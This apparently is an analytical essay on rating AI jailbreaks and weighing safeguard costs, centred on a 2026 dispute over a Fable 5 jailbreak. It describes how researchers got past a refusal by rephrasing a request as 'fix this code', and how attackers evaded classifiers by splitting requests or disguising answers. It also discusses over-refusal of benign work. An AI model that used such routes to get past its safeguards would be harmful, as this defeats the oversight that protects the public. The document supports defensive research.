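The Forum groups the first two axes as severity and the other two as likelihood. A jailbreak gets the top score of 3 for scope if it works on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign. For ease of deployment, a 3 means a novice can start an automated attack with little effort, and a 0 means an expert has to guide the model throughout. For ease of discovery, a 3 means anyone can look the technique up.

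Tom's Hardware's example of zero capability gain is a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell this service, so the attacker gains nothing unless the model does it better. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak with zero capability gain can still do harm. A customer who talks the furniture retailer's assistant into an undeserved £50 refund gains no hacking ability, but the retailer still loses the money.

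The lowest and highest scores on the Forum's first axis use different standards, at least as Tom's Hardware describes them. A score of 0 depends on how the jailbroken model compares with other tools, while a score of 3 depends on how it compares with the same model without safeguards. If a model can do no more than free tools even without safeguards, a complete jailbreak of it fits both scores. The 0 should probably take priority, since capability gain also limits the final rating, but it would help if the Forum made this explicit.

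Neither scale accounts for what a particular product lets the model do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes this criticism of Anthropic's proposal and compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The US government's cybersecurity agency required federal departments to fix flaws according to these scores, then replaced that rule with one that gives more weight to context. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's chatbot, so an operator can't adopt the developer's rating unchanged.

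Resilient Cyber also objects that companies would maintain the scale that rates their own models. The article's writer prefers a scoring project at OWASP, the security non-profit, but is a founding member of that project. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the objection with their experience of reporting jailbreaks. They write that developers listen but dispute the severity of the findings and decide alone when to fix them.

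### The suspension of Fable 5

The main question in the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was how much a jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. Amazon's researchers soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about it on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted officials that day or the next.

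The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

#### What Amazon's researchers did

*The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a detailed account of the test by Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who read Amazon's report. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. When they asked Fable 5 to review the code for security issues, it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the fixes.

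Anthropic's account is similar but adds that Fable 5 once produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. The two accounts may describe the same thing, because one way to test a fix is to try the attack it should stop.

#### The government's case

According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific reasons. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, said publicly that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak and that the controls were meant to get it fixed (*US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*, 2026). He urged the company to cooperate so that the government could lift the controls quickly. Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, supported the action.

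Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* adds that officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. Sacks wrote that he hoped Fable would return to general release. On this account, the suspension was a temporary measure to make Anthropic fix its product.

Anthropic's own claims support part of this case. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards kept users of the public version from using those abilities. An official who learned that researchers had bypassed those safeguards within days of the release could reasonably worry about what the same technique would produce next, even if the first results were minor.

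It is also fair to say that a safeguard failed, because Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block includes exploit development, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem is harder to check. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic might have judged the finding too minor to fix urgently, and officials might have taken that as a refusal.

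#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing specific to Mythos. It said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the government applied that standard to every company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process with clear legal rules and technical evidence.

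After the order, Anthropic gave Amazon's tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. On these results, the capability gain was zero and the finding would rate CJS-0.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion because it wanted to sell the model again. It also chose the test and the comparison models, several of which were its own earlier products. Another, Kimi K2.7-Code, may not have been available when the government acted, because AI Central dates its release to the day after the order. But the comparison doesn't depend on Kimi, since the statement of 12 June already named GPT-5.5, and other researchers could repeat the test.

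According to AI Central, Amazon had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and supplied most of its computing, but also sold competing models. Amazon therefore had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to weaken it, so we can't judge from its motives how serious the finding was.

#### What the comparison leaves open

Anthropic has strong evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence of what their technique could have obtained. If the test used only known flaws and fairly easy planted ones, we would expect weaker models to find them too. A better test would apply the same technique to vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 can find and other models can't. If Fable 5 found those as well, the jailbreak would be serious however trivial the first results were, but if it found only the easy ones, Anthropic would be right to call the jailbreak minor.

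The controls were a poor fit for either result. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal would have kept his access, and the order also cut off Mythos 5, whose users were approved partners. Given what officials knew that week, a short delay to run the better test would have been easier to defend than a ban based on nationality.

#### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement between the company and the department. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026)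 called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier blocks the request but doesn't change what the model can do. Anthropic's software instead sends a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. An attacker looking for the flaws in Amazon's report therefore loses little by being blocked. The classifier reduces risk mainly if the technique would also have worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, a possibility Anthropic's comparison didn't address.

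### When every developer points to another

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI could have defended GPT-5.5 by pointing to Opus 4.8. Let $V_i$ be the share of attacks that a criminal can complete with model $i$. The uplift from that model is

$$\max\left(0,\; V_i - \max_{j \neq i} V_j\right),$$

where $j$ covers every other model and tool he can use. Suppose two jailbroken models each let him complete 40% of his attacks, and his next best tool lets him complete 10%. Fixing either model alone changes nothing, so each developer measures an uplift of zero. If both developers fix their models, his success rate falls by 30 percentage points.

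The calculation is correct for a developer that wants to know what its own fix will achieve this week, but it is a poor reason for every developer to do nothing. A regulator can require all the leading developers to act, so it should compare a jailbreak with what attackers could do if all those developers had adequate safeguards.

Jailbreaks that work on many models make the problem worse. The *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework*, by 0din.ai, scores jailbreaks across models, topics and scenarios. A jailbreak that works on every leading model is clearly worse than one that works on a single model, but if each developer includes the others' jailbroken models in its baseline, none of them will measure any uplift. Anthropic avoided this in its argument about Fable 5, because it claimed that the other models found the flaws without a jailbreak.

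A common minimum standard would remove some of a developer's excuse for leaving a weakness unfixed because competitors have it too. In July 2026, FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a model that fails the standard is open to publicly documented techniques that other leading developers already defend against. Those defences show that the fix is possible, so a developer can't reasonably justify its own failure to adopt it by pointing to a competitor's.

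### Baselines that change

With Log4Shell, the baseline rose because defenders learned about a flaw. It can also rise because developers, including the one whose model is being assessed, release more capable models. If each new model lets attackers do 10% more than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attackers can do about 2.6 times as much. An assessor who always compares a jailbreak with the previous model will miss most of that increase.

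One remedy is to compare a jailbreak with both the tools available today and those available in a fixed year. The first comparison helps a developer decide how urgently to fix the jailbreak, and the second shows the public how much more attackers can do now than in that year. Developers' safety frameworks partly address the second comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that they set capability thresholds at which a model needs more safeguards, but admits that thresholds for cyberattacks are hard to set.

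Competitors can also change what counts as dangerous. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and considers the rest low-risk. If a rival releases a model that can easily find the same flaws, Anthropic can reclassify the task as low-risk even though Fable 5 hasn't changed. A classifier will struggle to apply this distinction, because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. This is one reason to block some harmless searches as well.

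Baselines can fall when developers improve their safeguards, but downloaded copies of open-weight models limit how far they fall. According to AI Central, the Chinese developer Zhipu announced another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, under a permissive licence within 24 hours of the order against Fable 5.

### Speed, scale and harms that need no uplift

A model can help an attacker a great deal without producing anything he couldn't have produced himself. Suppose a fraudster writes 20 personal letters a day by hand, and one recipient in 500 sends him money. He finds a victim about every 25 days. With a jailbroken model, he sends 2,000 letters of the same quality a day and finds four victims a day.

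Comparing single letters would show no capability gain, so under Anthropic's rule the scoring would stop before anyone considered ease of use. Anthropic partly avoids this problem for cyberattacks by counting faster work by experts as a capability gain. Assessors should do the same for any attacker who mainly lacks labour, such as the state group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. They should compare what the attacker can finish in a week with the model and without it.

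Anthropic's emphasis on experts would also be wrong for some other fields. Anthropic scores capability gain partly by whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices", which suits cyberattacks because novices can already download powerful tools. But in biology, a model that helped a novice do what any trained biologist can do might be among the most dangerous.

Some harms don't depend on uplift. A person who finds a sexual image of herself online is harmed even if another app could have made it. Marginal risk measures only how much a fix would reduce the total harm. A company may still be responsible for the harm its own product does, just as a shop that sells spirits to a child is at fault even if the shop next door would have sold them too.

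The baseline also depends on the time frame. For someone in a suicidal crisis, it is what that person would do in the next hour without the model's answer, so an assessor who treats everything on the internet as already available will underestimate the harm of an immediate answer.

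## What mitigation costs and when it pays

Even when a jailbreak lets an attacker do more than they otherwise could, preventing it may not be worth the drawbacks. Safeguards take computing and staff time, can delay answers and product releases, and block some people who want help with legitimate work.

### Computing, delay and refusals

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the drawbacks of its classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers. They generated the training examples from a constitution, meaning a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In a bug bounty, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody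 got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product.

A later version, built to block chemical weapons content, reduced jailbreak success in automated tests from 86% to under 5%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The refusal increase amounts to only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Refusals rose more for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would notice the classifiers far more than the average suggests.

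Classifiers can also make long answers take much longer to appear if they have to check the whole answer before the user sees any of it. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier avoids this by scoring the answer after every token, so the user can read the text as the model writes it, and the answer can be stopped partway through. During the bounty, an error in this setup let participants read up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

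Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways past the older design. Attackers could split a harmful request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. They therefore used one classifier that reads the question and answer together. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing, so they added a lightweight first stage that screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. It adds almost no computing and passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

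| System | Computing, relative to the older classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure compares the final system's computing needs with those of the older classifiers, not with those of the model itself. If the older classifiers added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the final system would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate because the two papers used different models.

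The evidence that the new system is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts. Because they found only one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is higher than the older system's measured rate. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

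On a service that handles a billion queries, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500,000 refusals, some of which are correct.

### Measuring both kinds of error

A developer can lower its refusal rate as far as it likes by letting more attacks through, and can stop every attack by refusing everything, so it has to measure both missed attacks and refusals of harmless requests on the same system. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) measured both with 500 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, it paired a request for a nerve agent laboratory protocol with one for aspirin, and a request for a plan for a modern version of a famous robbery with one for a history of the original.

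Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, such as whether the response gives specific quantities. A panel of three AI models answers them. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers, and the over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the tested model refuses. Lower scores are better on both.

On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which also uses unpublished prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 13.0 but refuses 21.1% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 refuses only 0.5% of them but has a risk score of 74.4. However, models that refuse similar shares of harmless prompts can have very different risk scores. Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning refuses 1.9% and has a risk score of 24.8, while the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro refuses 1.6% and has a risk score of 61.7. Making any one safeguard stricter can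 mean refusing more legitimate requests, but a better safeguard can reduce either harmful answers or mistaken refusals without increasing the other.

These over-refusal scores are not comparable with the 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, because FORTRESS's harmless prompts are written to resemble dangerous ones and most real traffic doesn't. The scores are closer to what a toxicologist or a historian of terrorism would experience. Knight and colleagues also left out offensive cybersecurity because they could not reliably separate harmful from legitimate uses, so the benchmark provides little evidence about over-refusal in that field, where it is a serious problem.

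### Fable 5's safety margin

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it accepted a high rate of over-refusal by setting the model's classifiers to block requests it knew were probably harmless. This "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier launch. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary reaches only content that was unlikely to be dangerous. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, acknowledged at the launch that the safeguards would initially block some benign requests (Fortune, 2026).

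The margin was widest in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An update in August reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but the model remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The safeguards still block some subjects, including toxicology, and this can exclude valuable work. Anthropic mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

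Most blocked requests go to a less capable model, so a student whose question about cell division is blocked still gets a good answer. People who need the best model lose more. Scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, give some idea of how much. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, and Mythos scores 60.9%. Chance may explain part of that gap, but Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's results.

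Anthropic also expects about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session with Fable 5.1 than with the previous safeguards. Part of this reduction comes from a rule change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. The change may well be right, but it doesn't show that the classifier has become better at telling attackers from defenders.

Safeguards also took up staff time that could have gone to other work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving people from other teams. It later announced a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. Bounties are cheap by comparison. Sharma and colleagues paid out $95,000 in total.

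### A decision rule

These costs can be set against the harm that a mitigation prevents. On average, a mitigation is worthwhile if

$$A \times \Delta s \times u \times L > C + B \times f \times v,$$

where, for one deployment over one year,

- $A$ is the number of attack attempts;
- $\Delta s$ is the fall in their success rate, so a fall from 30% to 10% is 0.2;
- $u$ is the share of the harm that the attackers could not otherwise cause;
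- $L$ is the loss per successful attack to people who did not consent to it;
- $C$ is the cost of running the mitigation, including computing and staff;
- $B$ is the number of benign requests;
- $f$ is the share of benign requests that the mitigation newly blocks; and
- $v$ is the value lost each time it blocks one.

"Success" has to mean that the harm happens. If $s$ were the rate at which a model gives forbidden answers and $L$ were the cost of an epidemic, every answer about a pathogen would count as an outbreak on the left side.

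The table applies the rule to four deployments, with invented numbers throughout. The surveying firm that labels its own reports considers a classifier to catch attempts to override its prompt. The furniture retailer, whose bot only answers questions, considers one that blocks abusive and off-topic messages. A company whose staff use a mail agent considers filtering planted instructions and requiring approval for some actions. The developer of a public frontier model considers classifiers for content about weapons that could kill many people.

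| | Closed pipeline | Question-answering bot | Mail agent | Public frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| $\Delta s$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.000009 |
| $u$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $L$ | £0 | £2 | £4,000 | £20 billion |
| **Harm prevented** | **£0** | **£2,000** | **£648,000** | **£90 million** |
| $C$ | £2,000 | £1,000 | £100,000 | £20 million |
| $B$ | 40,000 | 1 million | 5 million | 10 billion |
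| $f$ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| $v$ | £2 | £1.50 | £2 | £1 |
| **Cost** | **£2,080** | **£4,000** | **£150,000** | **£25 million** |
| Worthwhile? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding term | $L$ | $f$ | $\Delta s$ | $u$ |

For the closed pipeline, $L$ is zero because nobody outside the firm loses anything, so the classifier would be a waste of money however many jailbreaks the engineer tried. If the firm accepted contractors' reports, and contractors made ten attempts a year to pass off defective work at a cost of £1,000 each, the classifier would prevent £6,000 of harm and be worth buying.

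The retailer's classifier isn't worth its cost because it blocks 2,000 honest customers, losing £3,000 in sales. Without those false blocks, it would pay for itself. It would be just worthwhile at a false-block rate of 0.05%, but that may be hard to reach because off-topic questions are probably harder to recognise than questions about weapons. The retailer would do better to cap the length and number of answers. If a cap cost £100 a year, brought half the benefit, £1,000, and inconvenienced 50 customers, it would clearly be worth having.

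For the mail agent, mitigation covers its cost only if it reduces the attack success rate by at least 0.42 percentage points. The table assumes a reduction of 1.8 points, from 2% to 0.2%. A filter that stops only familiar attacks might achieve 0.3 points once attackers have adapted, and would then lose money.

The frontier model's classifiers are worth their cost only if attackers have no good substitute for the model. If a competitor's poorly defended model offered nearly the same help, $u$ might fall to 5%, and the classifiers would prevent only £9 million of harm.

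In the same example, the cost of a false block depends on what happens to the blocked request. Suppose the developer chose a wide safety margin that blocked 1% of benign requests. At £1 per block, the false blocks alone would cost £100 million, more than the harm prevented. If another model answered most of those requests adequately, the loss per block might fall to 10p and the total cost to £30 million.

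The rule adds up costs that fall on different people. The developer pays $C$, its users lose $v$, and strangers bear much of $L$. A company that counted only its own costs would leave out most of the harm to strangers and might reject a mitigation that is clearly worthwhile for society. Liability and regulation can correct this by making the company pay for some of that harm.

### Where the rule fails

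The rule is least reliable for rare catastrophes. In the frontier model example, the classifiers prevent one £20 billion disaster about every 220 years on average. That figure depends on a guess that they cut the success rate by nine in a million. If the true reduction were a tenth of that, the classifiers would prevent £9 million of harm a year and would not be worth their cost. No practical experiment can distinguish these two cases. People may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster they could not recover from, as they do when they insure a house.

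Nobody knows $A$ very well either, because monitoring counts only the attempts it detects. It can help to solve for the number of attempts at which the mitigation breaks even, which is about 2,300 a year for the mail agent. The company then only has to judge whether its staff are likely to receive more planted emails than that.

When attackers adapt to a mitigation, some give up or switch to another product, which reduces $A$, and others find ways around it, which reduces $\Delta s$. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found new kinds of attack on Anthropic's classifiers within about a year of the original paper. A company should therefore estimate $\Delta s$ from tests in which attackers have had time to study the defence, and repeat the calculation when someone publishes a new technique.

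Legal duties apply even when complying does more harm than good. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, Anthropic could not keep serving them by arguing that the ban did more harm than good. A company can use the rule to find the cheapest way to comply with a law, but not to decide whether to comply.

### Misuse safety cases

When a catastrophe is possible, a developer needs a more careful method. One option is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm or, if it has that ability, that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

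*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for an imaginary developer. It considers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its model doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold.

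Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Paid red-teamers then try to get answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each person has completed after each hour of work. When a red-teamer would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds a time penalty instead, because real bans would make the results erratic. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts.

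The developer then estimates the risk in three situations: without the model, with an unprotected model, and with the safeguards in place. In each situation $X$, the expected annual harm is

$$R(X) = aD\int_0^\infty p_X(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage per success, $p_X(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time $t$ on it, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to persist. The model's uplift is the risk with safeguards minus the risk without the model.

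Safeguards reduce the risk by making attackers spend more time. If a novice would make $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards for $r$ requests takes $E(r)$ extra days, then

$$p_{post}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{pre}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right),$$

where "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day. Without safeguards he needs 20 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 60, he needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and many attackers would give up before then.

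In the example, red-teamers keep searching for jailbreaks after release, including on black markets, and the developer has a month to correct any rise in risk before it crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took about three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use the answers. A month would be too long if the harm could follow within days.

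This method treats the left side of the decision rule much more thoroughly. It estimates how attackers behave over time and subtracts the risk without the model, which serves the same purpose as $u$. But it doesn't count the burden on legitimate users, so a developer could satisfy it with a model that refuses everything. The developer still needs a measure of over-refusal, such as FORTRESS, to choose between two sets of safeguards that both keep the risk below the threshold.

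Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes, for example, that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attack takes. They also say the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm. This rules out using it for sexual images of real people, where one success is enough to cause harm. Even so, the method requires developers to write down their assumptions, so outsiders can dispute a particular number instead of a general claim that the model is safe.

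### Identity checks, tiered access and monitoring

There is often a less burdensome way to reduce harm than making a model refuse more. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) also lists user verification, different levels of access, monitoring, and help for the people who defend against attacks. These measures burden different groups.

Identity checks make bans more effective, because a banned attacker can't easily open another account. They don't block any particular request, so they add little to $f$. But every user has to complete them, and some have good reasons not to, such as a woman asking about an abusive partner who can read her post. The checks also fail against someone who has stolen an account.

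Tiered access reduces the burden of strict safeguards on professionals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic has described vetting such users manually, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, complies with its policies and protects its information. This takes staff time and favours large institutions over independent researchers and small laboratories. Access can also depend on country, since Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States.

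Monitoring doesn't interrupt honest users, but it may catch an attacker only after he has what he needs, so it suits long campaigns better than single requests. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak its models. The company also pays outside firms to search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

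The main drawback of monitoring is the loss of privacy, because the developer has to keep and examine conversations. Anthropic's planned system for business customers would store the data in the customer's own cloud, and the customer's staff would do any human review by default. This would suit a bank that worries about a stolen key or a dishonest employee. It would offer less protection if the customer were a front for the attacker, because only Anthropic's automated checks could then stop the attack.

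### Defences outside the model

Other people can also make attacks less harmful. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. This reduces the damage from every attacker, including one with an open-weight model or no model at all, so it remains useful when $u$ is low. The retailer that lets only its checkout set prices gets a similar benefit on a small scale. However, such changes take time and money, and some harms, such as the editing of people's photographs, have no good downstream defence.

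In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that most of the effort should go here. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their main reason is that harm depends on context, which an attacker can withhold from the model. Suppose someone asks for a polite email that tells a customer to open the attached invoice. The text is the same whether the attachment is an invoice or malware. Refusing such requests would deny help to some criminals but fail thousands of honest businesses. The recipient's mail filter is much better placed to stop the attack because it can inspect the attachment.

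The best reply to the essay is that context matters more for some requests than for others. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with much of the essay but objects to blanket statements. He argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that someone has to work out which is best in each case. Detailed instructions for producing a nerve agent are dangerous enough that a developer can withhold them without knowing why a person wants them. The few people who need them can use a vetted programme, and no downstream defence is good enough to rely on alone.

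Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger for cyberattacks like the one in which a state group used Claude Code for tasks that each looked legitimate. But it is a stronger objection to judging requests in isolation than to developers' safeguards in general, because a developer can also monitor what an account does over time.
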